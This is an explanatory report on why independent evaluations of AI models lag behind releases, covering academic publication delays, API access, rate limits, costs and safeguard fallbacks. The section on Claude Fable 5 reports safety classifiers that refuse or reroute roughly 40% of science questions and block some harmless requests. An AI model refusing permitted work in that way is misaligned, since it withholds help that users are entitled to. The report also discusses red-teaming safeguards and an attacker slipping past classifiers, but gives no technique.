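| Test | Model | Delay in days | Compared with automated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own work, October | GPT-6 Astra | At most 49, from 4 September | Strong scores, but no work up to the employee standard |
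| Epoch AI's own work, November | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 1 | 17 points behind a model level with it on the ECI |
| Inventing a training method | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 | Far behind people, despite strong coding |
| Inventing a training method | Claude Fable 5 | 120 | Far behind people, despite strong coding |
| Laboratory trial | Mid-2025 models | About 240 | No clear benefit, despite strong biology scores |
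| UK hacking test | GPT-5.5 | About 7 | Confirmed strong hacking ability |
| US evaluation, abilities | DeepSeek V3.1 | 40 | Confirmed the gap to American models |
| US evaluation, security | DeepSeek R1-0528 | 125 | Found weaknesses that ability scores don't cover |
| Review of hacking evidence | Claude Mythos Preview | 55–84 from announcement | Confirmed one ability, left another uncertain |

The slower tests changed assessments of a model most when they measured something different from the benchmarks, such as whether an employer would accept the work or whether a beginner could use the advice. When they measured much the same ability as a benchmark, their results mostly agreed with it. The November comparison is the clearest case where a difference mattered for choosing between models. By 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2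 had set a record of 174 on the ECI, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon reached a similar level. Someone choosing by that index would have considered the two models equally good, but Epoch AI's graders found a large gap between them.

How well a late result holds up also depends on whether it shows that a model can or can't do something. If a test shows that a model can break into a company network, that is still true of the model a year later, and newer models can probably do it too. A finding that models can't do something may already be out of date when it appears. Fable 5.1 averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, and less than a month later its successor averaged about 82%. This problem is greatest for the laboratory trial, because it tested models from mid-2025 and a false sense of safety about biology could be dangerous.

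## Academic studies

The laboratory trial came out about eight months after it began, which is quick for academic work. Journal articles that test language models typically appear more than sixteen months after the release of the newest model they include. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams*, for example, came out in January 2025 and covers models as they stood in late November and early December 2023. The researchers listed publication delay among the study's limitations.

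Several large studies from 2026 measure this lag. They leave little doubt that most papers test models that developers have since replaced, but the reasons are less clear.

### How old the models are

Gabashvili's *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to 28 November 2026 that evaluate general-purpose language models. For each one, Gabashvili counted the days from the release of the newest model tested to the paper's first appearance online. The median was 474 days, and the middle half of the papers fell between 284 and 721 days.

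| Year of publication | Median age, all papers (days) | Journal articles | Preprints | Oldest tenth, at least | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 | 261 | 142 | 365 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 | 504 | 226 | 654 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 | 564 | 307 | 996 | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 | 569 | 228 | 1,295 | 97.0% |
| **All years** | **474** | **504.5** | **218** | – | **91.1%** |

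Part of the rise after 2023 was inevitable, because ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and a paper from 2023 could hardly test an old chat model. The way of finding papers also changed, from earlier review articles for nearly all the 2023 papers to new database searches for nearly all the 2026 papers. The small improvement in 2026 doesn't extend to journal articles, whose median age rose by five days. In a tenth of the 2026 papers, the newest model tested was about three and a half years old or older.

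The 97% refers to 690 of the 711 papers from 2026 for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the model tested, meaning a later model from the same developer's line. If the models in the other 21 papers from that year had no successor, the share would still be 94%. The share depends as much on how quickly developers replace models as on how quickly researchers publish. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 74 days, and very few academic studies could appear in that time. A successor isn't necessarily better at the task studied, and the older model may still be in use.

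Results for medical papers are similar. The median model age was 14.2 months in Gabashvili's sample of 1,426 health-related papers, and Kim and colleagues found the same median in a separate sample of 5,343 medical publications.

These ages leave out studies that are still in progress, under review or abandoned. For a model released this autumn, the only academic papers so far are those that were completed quickly.

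In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) checked 40 papers published between July 2025 and July 2026 and found a median of 281 days, lower than Gabashvili's figure. The difference means little because Iacono picked the papers by hand to cover many subjects and coded them alone, and more than a third were preprints. One article came out three days after the journal accepted it, but its newest model was already about 287 days old. Of the 40 papers, 35 included a model family with a newer version available, and only three clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

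### Where the time goes

Many journals print the date on which they received a manuscript. That date divides the model's age into two parts:

age at publication = age when the journal receives the paper + time from receipt to publication

Gabashvili found usable dates for 545 of the 1,622 journal articles. For these articles, the model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the paper, and publication took a median of 137 days more. These figures total 436 days, less than the 504.5 days for all journal articles. The difference may arise because medians don't have to add up, or because the articles with usable dates aren't typical.

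Of the articles with usable dates, 494 were published after the release of a successor to the model they tested. For 398 of those (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the article, so even instant publication could have put only the other 96 out before the successor.

The time before a journal receives a paper matters even more for papers with the oldest models. Within each year, Gabashvili compared the quarter of articles with the oldest models to the quarter with the newest. The average difference in model age was 719 days, of which 606 had built up before receipt.

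The 299 days include more than research time. They cover any months when the model was available but nobody had started the study, as well as design, ethics approval, data collection and writing. If another journal reviewed the paper for six months and rejected it, those six months also count, because they came before the publishing journal received it. The 137 days therefore leave out some peer review, but they include the researchers' own revisions and the journal's production work.

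### Distance from the best model

Model age treats all models released on the same day as equal, even if one is much more capable. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured the lag in capability instead. They searched an academic database for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and used a language model to sort through 112,303 candidates. This left 18,574 papers that test named models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. For 12,668 of them, Gringras and Salahshoor could calculate a gap on Epoch AI's capability scale, the ECI:

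gap = ECI of the best model available at the time of the test − ECI of the best model in the paper

The median gap was 10.45 points, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and it widened by 4.07 points a year.

The formula needs the test date, which few papers give. Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse the full text of about a quarter of the papers, and only 18.4% of those gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that was later. They also tried other assumptions.

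| Assumed days from test to publication | Median gap (ECI points) | Widening per year (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The 180 days roughly match the usual time from submission to publication, so the main estimate assumes that researchers test a model at about the time they submit the paper. In practice, they have to analyse the results and write them up before submitting. If they ran the tests earlier, the best model available then was weaker, and the true gap is smaller than the estimate.

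The papers that state a test date support this. Among the 746 with a usable ECI score, the median gap is only 3.52 points, close to the full sample's figure if tests take place a year before publication. But these papers are unusual. About 28% of medical papers state the date, compared with 5% of coding papers, and researchers who record it may choose their models with more care. Both the delay before publication and these differences between papers probably contribute to the smaller gap, but Gringras and Salahshoor don't separate their effects.

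The first row of the table is more useful to a reader who wants to know how far behind a new paper is. It compares the tested model with the best one available on the day of publication, so it needs hardly any guesses about test dates. The best available ECI score rose by about 12.5 points a year in this period, so a gap of 14.84 points is about fourteen months of progress.

Vague model names add another uncertainty. About 1,900 of the papers name only "ChatGPT" as their main model, and Gringras and Salahshoor treat this as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early and weak version. They could check 189 of these papers against the full text. In 119, the researchers had used a model closer to the best one available than GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and in none had they used one further away. Leaving out every paper that mentions ChatGPT without a version lowers the median gap to 7.49 points. Assuming researchers always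 used the best model ChatGPT offered at the time lowers it to 2.21. The gap never disappears, and it also appears with arena ratings and Artificial Analysis's index, but its size depends heavily on such choices.

The gap has not widened steadily, so the average increase of 4.07 points a year is a poor basis for predicting the next few years. The median gap was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 onwards. A likely reason is that many early papers tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already available. In 2024, GPT-4 became the most common main model and was still close to the best. Newer models then widened their lead over GPT-4, but many researchers kept using it.

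### Preprints and journals

Preprints are papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. All the studies that compare preprints with journal articles find that the preprints cover newer models.

| Study | Measure | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabashvili | Median model age at publication | 504.5 days | 218 days |
| Iacono | Median model age at publication | 395 days | 56 days |
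| Gringras and Salahshoor | Median gap at the assumed test date | 12.63 ECI points | 2.91 ECI points |

The last row probably exaggerates the difference. The assumed 180 days between test and publication is too short for many journal articles and too long for many preprints, which researchers can post as soon as they have written them.

Preprints test newer models than journal articles do, and skipping peer review explains only part of the difference. Gabashvili compared the age of models in preprints on the day of posting with the age of those in journal articles on the day the journal received the manuscript, before any review. After adjustment for the year and for how the papers were found, the preprints' models were still 109 days younger (95% interval 66 to 152 days). The preprints and articles were different papers, so people who post preprints may work faster or choose newer models.

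The difference in model age between types of publication was no longer statistically significant in a fuller analysis that also accounted for which model each paper tested. This is only weak evidence against the difference, because a paper's year and its model's release date determine most of the model's age, which leaves little for the type of publication to explain.

A recent preprint can still cover only old models. Iacono lists three preprints from 15 July 2026 in which the newest models were between 455 and 722 days old.

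### Why researchers test old models

Researchers take a long time to adopt new models. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cite them, counting only papers that used the model to produce a scientific result. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after four years, while use of those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half. The time to peak fell by about 27% with each later release year. The data end in 2025, so they could not capture a late peak for 2023 models, but the trend held when Trišović excluded the youngest models. Even a year and a half is far longer than most developers now take to release a successor.

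In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) tested whether medical researchers are switching to newer models. They gathered 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed and found a release date for the newest model family in 5,775 of them. The average lag between that release and the paper's publication grew from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026.

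Some growth is automatic, because a model that gets no more updates becomes one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023. The lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached almost eleven quarters. It actually grew by 0.329, so

share of the ageing offset = 1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

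Researchers are switching to newer models, but at little more than half the rate needed to keep the lag constant. The true rate could be lower, since many papers name a model family without specifying the version. If researchers had always used the earliest version of each family they named, the lag would have grown about twice as fast.

Researchers also often test a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family is available. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers that did this, counting only pairs of models released within 90 days of each other. Many of these papers are included only because "ChatGPT" was assumed to mean GPT-3.5 Turbo. Excluding papers that don't specify the version of ChatGPT leaves 1,981, still about a fifth of the papers with a score.

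The weaker model scored a median of 12.63 points below the stronger one, but this figure depends heavily on one release date. It is the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which make up 2,588 of the 4,014 pairs. Gringras and Salahshoor date the two models exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's release by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, lowers the median to 8.54 points. The price of API use is an obvious possible reason for choosing a weaker model, but nobody has recorded the researchers' budgets or reasons.

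In the medical records, the typical randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with three months for the typical preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that the choice of model explains more of this gap than the length of the trial does. Among papers on model families that developers still update, randomised trials had about the same lag as other studies. The trials differed mainly in how often they tested a discontinued family: 62% did, compared with 16% of preprints.

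This argument is weaker than it seems because a slow trial can look like a poor choice of model. A trial that started in 2023 with the ChatGPT model that was then current, and came out in 2025, counts as a study of a discontinued model family.

The method also seems to understate the lag for model families that are still being updated. GPT-4 first came out in March 2023, yet papers that name it have a median lag of only one quarter, so the calculation probably uses the dates of later versions. A slow trial of such a family would therefore appear to have a short lag, whichever version it tested. Only 22 randomised trials tested a family that developers still update, so the comparison could easily miss a difference of a month or more.

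Gabashvili's data offer better evidence against study length as the main cause. When the papers were received or posted, the median age of the models was 275 days in complex evaluations and 265.5 in basic ones. If long, demanding studies were the main cause, that gap should be larger. Models in papers with human graders were about 54 days older than those in papers with automated scoring, but the difference could be due to chance, and Gabashvili could tell the type of grading for only 40% of the papers. Both comparisons use rough labels and mix a few trials with many exam-style tests, so study length may still matter a lot for trials and very little for the rest.

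Peer review takes months, so it certainly contributes to the ECI gap, but how much is unknown. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against estimating its share by subtracting a typical review time from the total. A study's researchers may have chosen a model that was already far behind, and papers that take longer to publish may also differ in other ways from those that appear quickly.

For ordinary tests with fixed questions, the choice of an old or weak model probably contributes more to the delay than the work itself. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026. Running a set of exam questions takes far less time than that, even with careful grading. But the data don't show when each study began, so there is no way to tell whether a team chose an old model or chose a new one and then took a year to write up the results.

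### From one old model to "AI"

A study of an older model misleads mainly when readers don't know which model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical but realistic case in which a team tests GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without tools, web search or examples in the prompt. In the abstract, which is all that many people read, the team concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper turns this into a headline about AI, and doctors and officials then cite the result as a fact about the systems they could buy today.

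The problem is common at the first of these steps, at least. About 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general. A language model did most of the labelling, and Gringras and Salahshoor corrected for its errors using 231 papers that people had also labelled. The corrected share was between 50% and 59%, depending on which of the two human coders they relied on. The share also seems to be rising. It grew from 42% of the hand-labelled papers in 2022–2024 to 60% in 2025–2026.

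A general conclusion can be justified. A test of many leading models supports one much better than a test of a single weak model, but the count doesn't distinguish between them. A narrower measure, limited to papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning, found that in 8.9% the best model tested was at least 12 ECI points behind, the test settings were weak or poorly described, and the abstract drew a general conclusion without any comparison with people.

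Readers often can't recover the missing details from the paper. Among papers on reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts say whether reasoning was on. Reasoning effort alone can change a score by many points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, so a result reported without the setting could come from a much weaker system than readers would expect from the model's name.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* gives an example from February 2026. An Oxford University study had found that people often got wrong health advice when they used AI. The participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. The researchers had registered the trial in advance and named the models, but others left out the names when they retold the result.

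The finding could still hold for newer models. According to Axios, most of the wrong advice came from how people asked their questions. A newer model might deal better with a vague description of symptoms, or users might still leave out the same important facts, and only a new trial could show which.

None of these studies reran the papers' experiments on newer models, so they can't show how many conclusions would change. Gringras and Salahshoor did check whether negative findings come from weaker models than positive ones, as one might expect if old models were making AI look bad. The difference was −0.29 ECI points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20, so they found no clear difference between the two groups. Some negative findings may still fail on a current model, but the same could be true of reassuring findings about errors or safeguards.

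Iacono suggests judging each conclusion separately. A statement of GPT-4o's score in September 2024 will always be true, but a general claim that language models get that score may be false by the time the paper appears. Scores, rankings and statements that a model can't do something go out of date quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o and 74.9% for GPT-5, though with different test setups. Typical kinds of error may last longer than scores. Findings about whether students trust a model, or how doctors fit it into their work, can remain useful for years if they don't depend much on the model's ability. Iacono's proposal is reasonable, but nobody has yet tested how quickly each kind of finding ages.

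Researchers may also be unable to repeat an old test because the model has been withdrawn. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in that study were no longer available to query on 17 August 2026. At least one of the ten, Gemma 3, has downloadable weights, so other researchers could still run it. If only the developer can run a withdrawn model, outsiders cannot check whether a surprising result was an error.

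### The case for slower studies

If every study had to test the latest model, researchers would run more benchmarks and fewer trials. Benchmark organisations already run benchmarks within days of a release. Academics add most by studying how people behave when they use a model, as the laboratory trial did with novices, and these studies are the hardest to do quickly.

Prospective studies, which follow participants forward in time, are scarce. Of the 11,628 records of medical papers that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined, only 296, or 2.5%, came from randomised, controlled or other prospective studies. Only seven of the 678 records on systems in which models act as agents were prospective, as were 0.7% of papers on safeguards. A hospital that wants to know whether staff catch a model's mistakes will find very few trials among the thousands of quicker papers.

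Fast publication also has drawbacks. A preprint with a badly designed test misleads readers from the day it appears, when reviewers might have caught the flaw first. Tests of older models also matter while organisations still use them. A clinic whose software runs on a two-year-old model learns more from a good trial of that model than from a quick score for its successor. Gabashvili warns against treating a model's newness as a measure of quality, because this would discourage researchers from repeating earlier work or deliberately studying old models.

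Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, argues more broadly in Axios that peer-reviewed studies are needed because otherwise the only checks on AI development are the companies' own. This argument leaves out METR, the government institutes and the other outside testers. But an academic who pays for ordinary access and publishes in a journal is usually more independent than those testers, because the academic doesn't need early access or a developer's approval.

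However long a study takes to appear, it should state which version of the model it tested. This takes one sentence, and several groups have proposed reporting standards that would require it. In the medical records, 83% of the papers that compare models specified the version or gave equivalent details, but only half of the randomised trials did. Readers of the other trials can't tell exactly which system was tested, even after waiting almost two years for a careful result.

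## Access to the model: missing APIs, rate limits and terms of use

Other causes delay most academic studies far more than access to the model does. But a tester who wants results within days may wait longer for access than the test takes to run.

### Models without a public API

In 2025, Google offered Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that uses much more computing power on each question, in the Gemini app but not through an API. To test it on FrontierMath, a benchmark of 350 hard mathematics problems, Epoch AI had four people enter the problems in the app over several days. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, they saved each answer and a screenshot showing that Deep Think was switched on, and a colleague then checked the screenshots. When the app gave no answer, they tried again up to ten times, and nine problems still had none. Google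 commissioned the work, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

Working by hand also meant that Deep Think's scores were not fully comparable with those of other models. Epoch AI's usual scaffold gives a model a Python tool and a separate tool for submitting answers, while Deep Think used the app's built-in code tool and web search. Some answers were in a format that the grading software couldn't read, so Epoch AI's staff read them and accepted nine. This raised the score by three percentage points to 29% on the three easier tiers, and by two points to 10% on the hardest.

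Repeating a test by hand is even less practical. In a later analysis of FrontierMath, Epoch AI had 32 runs of GPT-5 and only one of Deep Think. Repeats can reveal abilities that a single run misses. For example, Epoch AI first tested GPT-5 Pro by hand on 48 of the hardest problems and ran it again when the API opened. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six problems each time, but eight different ones in total.

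Apps also give testers less control. Grok 4 Heavy had no API either, and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that in the app it searched the web so readily that it often found write-ups of the problems it was supposed to solve.

Developers still release some models without full API access. Paid ChatGPT users got GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, but OpenAI held back full API access because of the model's hacking ability, according to *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026). OpenAI says the API opened on 24 February. METR published its time horizon for the model four days earlier, so it either had special access or used OpenAI's Codex tool.

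| Model | First offered in 2026 | API open to developers generally | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February, to paid ChatGPT users | 24 February | 19 days |
| Muse Spark | 8 April | By 9 July, for version 1.1 | Up to 92 days |
| GPT-5.5 | About 23 April, in Codex and ChatGPT | 24 April | About 1 day |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October, to selected cyber defenders | Not open on 29 October | – |

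When Meta launched Muse Spark, only selected partners could use the API, in a "private preview" (Fortune, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) still gave the model's Intelligence Index score on launch day, because Meta had provided early access. By July, developers could use an API for the newest version, Muse Spark 1.1, according to a second Fortune article (2026). A tester who had waited three months for that API would have been testing an updated model.

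Google first showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September, according to Mills (2026) in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, and paying users got it about two weeks later. Its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, also went to cyber defenders first. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Carbon was already first on the Intelligence Index and fourth in Arena's web-development ranking. At that point Google had promised developers access "as soon as possible" without giving a date (TrustList, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). Independent scores for Carbon were therefore public before anyone outside Google's chosen group could use the model to check them.

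### Approval before the first request

Some models have an API that only approved customers may use. Customers who want OpenAI's models for advanced security work must apply to its Daybreak programme and supply extra identification and details of their professional use, according to OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*. OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber to its API under this programme on 5 November 2026. Six days earlier, it had released GPT-6 Rosalind, a biology model, to approved organisations for their internal research. Google has an equivalent programme for cyber defenders and runs due diligence checks on applicants, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*.

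These programmes suit a bank's security team or a drug company, but an independent tester who wants to publish a comparison may not qualify. Government testers have had easier access to at least one model. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute access to GPT-5.4-Cyber so that they could evaluate its hacking abilities and safeguards.

A table of delays leaves out models that are never released to the general public, although these models may be the strongest available for hacking or biology.

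### How rate limits stretch a test

Once a tester has access, the rate limit sets a minimum time for the runs:

time = number of runs × tokens per run / tokens allowed per minute

A hypothetical test of 1,000 runs, each using 2 million tokens, needs 2 billion tokens. With a rate limit of 2 million tokens a minute, it takes about 17 hours. At a tenth of that limit it takes seven days, and if four testers share the lower limit equally and each run the full test, they need four weeks. The table compares these illustrative limits with the ones OpenAI publishes for GPT-6 Astra.

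| Limit | Tokens a minute | Minimum time for 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative: full quota | 2,000,000 | 17 hours |
| Illustrative: a tenth of it | 200,000 | 7 days |
| Illustrative: a tenth, shared by four | 50,000 each | 28 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, lowest tier | 1,000,000 | 33 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, middle tier | 4,000,000 | 8 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest tier | 40,000,000 | 50 minutes |

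At the highest tier, the limit hardly matters, because a single long task can take most of an hour anyway. The cap on the number of requests is also rarely a problem. Even the lowest tier allows 5,000 requests a minute, so the 78,000 that two of Artificial Analysis's benchmarks could need could be sent in 16 minutes.

Anthropic limits input and output tokens separately. One table in Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists limits of 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Fable 5.2, a quarter of those for Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose that 1.9 million of the 2 million tokens in each run are input, as they might be for an agent that rereads its history at every step. If all the input tokens count towards the limit, the hypothetical test takes 2.6 days with Fable 5.2 and 16 hours with Opus 5.5.

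Established testers have an advantage with rate limits. OpenAI automatically moves customers to a higher tier as their total purchases grow, so a new research team starts near the bottom. Anthropic customers can request a higher limit once they use at least half of their current one, according to the company's support page on rate limits. Anthropic's limits apply to a whole organisation, so two research groups with one university account would have to share them.

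Technical problems also delay tests. OpenAI's servers can reject traffic that increases too quickly, so testers can't always start every run at once. Even large companies have trouble with other developers' APIs. When Google (2026) compared Gemini 3 Deep Think with its competitors, it left out GPT-5.2's result on a programming benchmark because requests to OpenAI's API kept timing out. It also left out two of Claude Opus 4.6's olympiad results because the model returned empty responses.

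Testers described a shared quota like the one in the example to Axios in July 2026. They said they often share a single rate-limited endpoint (an access point to the model) with other testers and quickly reach its cap. They were describing testing before release, when time is also short. In five days at 50,000 tokens a minute, a tester could finish only 180 of the 1,000 runs.

After release, a tester who pays for access has a separate quota. Judging by the published limits, the runs probably take hours or days, so rate limits alone can't explain delays of several months.

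### Data retention and private tasks

Testers who use private benchmarks care whether their prompts are stored. METR, for example, requires zero data retention for its private tasks, meaning the company running the model stores nothing after the model has answered.

This requirement can slow tests of open-weight models, since METR first has to find a suitable company to run the models. METR doesn't report how long each stage took, so the search may have taken only a small part of the 13-day delay for Kimi K2 Thinking or the 45-day delay for DeepSeek-R1.

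Data retention rules can also prevent a test. Anthropic required everyone who used Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under this rule because they would have exposed its private tasks. ARC Prize offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. This dispute probably explains why Fable 5 still had no published score on ARC-AGI-3 when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra 86 days later.

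Asking for zero retention doesn't always solve the problem. According to the trade site TestingCatalog, OpenAI restricts its security models more tightly for customers whose data it doesn't store, because it can see less about who is using the models and why. Testers who ask for zero retention to protect their tasks may therefore have more trouble getting access to these models.

### When a weaker model answers

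Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Claude Mythos 5, with added safeguards. Programs called classifiers checked whether each prompt involved cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or the engineering of AI models. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered any prompt they flagged. Testers using the API got a refusal instead, and could either count it as a failure or have the software send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

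With this fallback, a benchmark score combines two models:

score = (1 − r) × F + r × O

Here r is the share of tasks that went to Opus 4.8, F is Fable 5's score on the tasks it handled, and O is Opus 4.8's score on the rest. The formula doesn't account for how well Fable 5 would have done on the tasks it never received.

The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes little difference to the score on a broad benchmark. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. If Fable 5 had completed those tasks itself and scored 20 points higher on them than Opus 4.8, the overall score would have risen by only 1.6 points.

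The effect was much larger on science questions. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports.

| Benchmark | With Opus 4.8's answers | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

If Fable 5 was about 93% accurate on the GPQA questions it answered, it must have refused roughly 40% of the set. The higher score includes another model's answers and the lower one counts refusals as wrong answers, so neither measures Fable 5's knowledge of science.

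Testers could also miss the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded it in a separate log entry instead of in the answer. Agents' Last Exam reported a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 22.0% on all tasks. On the coding benchmark ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score with fallback would reflect only Opus 4.8's performance.

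On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, Anthropic reported 78.0% for Mythos 5 without the classifiers and 40.0% for Opus 4.8, according to the software company Vellum. A test of the public product would give a result near the lower figure. That result would fairly describe what an ordinary customer gets, but a hospital's security staff who relied on it would badly underestimate the danger if an attacker found a way past the classifiers.

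The classifiers can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic acknowledges on its support site that they block some harmless requests, and it has kept adjusting them since the launch. A second run of the same benchmark could therefore produce a different score because fewer tasks go to the weaker model. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-6 Astra may also stop a conversation for review while an agent is working, which could ruin a test run that has already lasted hours.

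*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is close to true for hacking and biology, where Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all questions. Only testers with access to Mythos 5, such as METR, could try to measure those abilities directly. The conclusion is too strong for most office work and coding, where many tasks never triggered a fallback.

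### Terms of use and account bans

Researchers have to try to get around a model's safeguards to test them. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, leading companies' terms of service prohibit much of this work, and researchers risk bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith.

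Researchers without connections to the big AI companies have the most to fear. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the researcher Shayne Longpre said that many of them worry about losing their accounts, which has happened at several companies, or about hurting their chances of a job there. His testimony doesn't show how many studies researchers have dropped or delayed, and a table of delays would not include the dropped ones.

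AI as Normal Technology's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* distinguishes two kinds of protection. With a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws and can justify their actions in court. The company could still suspend their accounts or limit their requests, and a technical safe harbour would protect them against that. The technical kind matters more for how long tests take to appear, because a researcher whose account is suspended can't finish the test, even with legal protection.

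The proposals have since become more detailed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommends protection for researchers together with a shared system for reporting flaws, and the Knight Institute at Columbia University supports its recommendations. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, introduced a standard set of permissions and legal protections for AI testing (SiliconANGLE, *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*, 2026). Such a framework helps researchers only if the company whose model they test has adopted it.

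US law partly protects independent testers. CyberScoop compares HackerOne's plan with a 2022 Justice Department policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. The US Copyright Office has concluded that the ban on breaking digital locks doesn't apply to several common techniques for testing AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law called this a partial win, because the office granted no exemption and other techniques may still be illegal.

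The risk of losing an account affects tests of safeguards, mostly on models that only the developer can run, but not ordinary sets of mathematics or coding questions. The US government's testers could download DeepSeek's model, so they could try to break its safeguards without that risk.

### Developers' reasons

OpenAI delayed the API for GPT-5.3-Codex because it was the first model the company had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack, but an API would have let customers run it automatically on a large scale, which benchmark testers also need to do. A hacking benchmark and a real attack can look very similar to the developer, since both can involve thousands of unattended requests about breaking into computers. Checking who is sending the requests is a reasonable response, though OpenAI admits that its checks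 won't prevent all misuse.

Scarce computing capacity is the other main reason. OpenAI says it sets rate limits to keep access "fair and reliable" for everyone. This makes sense after release, when millions of people want to use a new model, but is less convincing before release, when there are only a few testers. The smaller quota in the invented example, 200,000 tokens a minute, is one two-hundredth of what a single customer on the highest tier can use with GPT-6 Astra. If real pre-release quotas are anywhere near that size, most developers could give each tester a separate one, unless they have set aside very few machines for the unreleased model.

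Fear of misuse is also a weaker reason to refuse testers whose identity the developer has checked, as OpenAI's arrangement with the two government institutes shows. But developers who admit only testers they have approved also decide who can publish the first independent results.

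## The cost of testing and the capacity of testers

A tester with full access to a new model still has to pay for the tokens and find people to do the work. The tokens for testing one model can cost from under $100 to $20,000. A shortage of money or staff seldom slows a test already running, but it limits how many models a group can test and how often it can repeat each task.

### The cost formula

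cost = tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token + staff + infrastructure + human baselines

Infrastructure includes the computers the agents work on and any language models that grade the answers. Human baselines are people's attempts at the tasks, which show how hard the tasks are.

The hypothetical test of 1,000 runs with 2 million tokens each uses 2 billion tokens, which would cost $20,000 at an assumed $10 per million. Output usually costs more than input. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so if 5% of the tokens are output, the test would cost $24,000.

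The cost of a test grows faster than the length of the task, because an agent typically rereads its whole history at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a small benchmark of construction finance, about 97% of the tokens were input for this reason. If each of *n* steps adds *s* tokens, the agent reads about *s* × *n*²/2 tokens in total. At 1,500 tokens per step, doubling a run from 50 to 100 steps raises the total from about 1.9 million to about 7.5 million tokens, which roughly quadruples the cost.

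Developers reduce this cost by discounting cached tokens, which the model has already processed at an earlier step. Anthropic charges $0.25 per million cached tokens for Fable 5.1, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when the model was released. If 90% of the input in the hypothetical test is cached, the bill falls from $24,000 to about $7,800.

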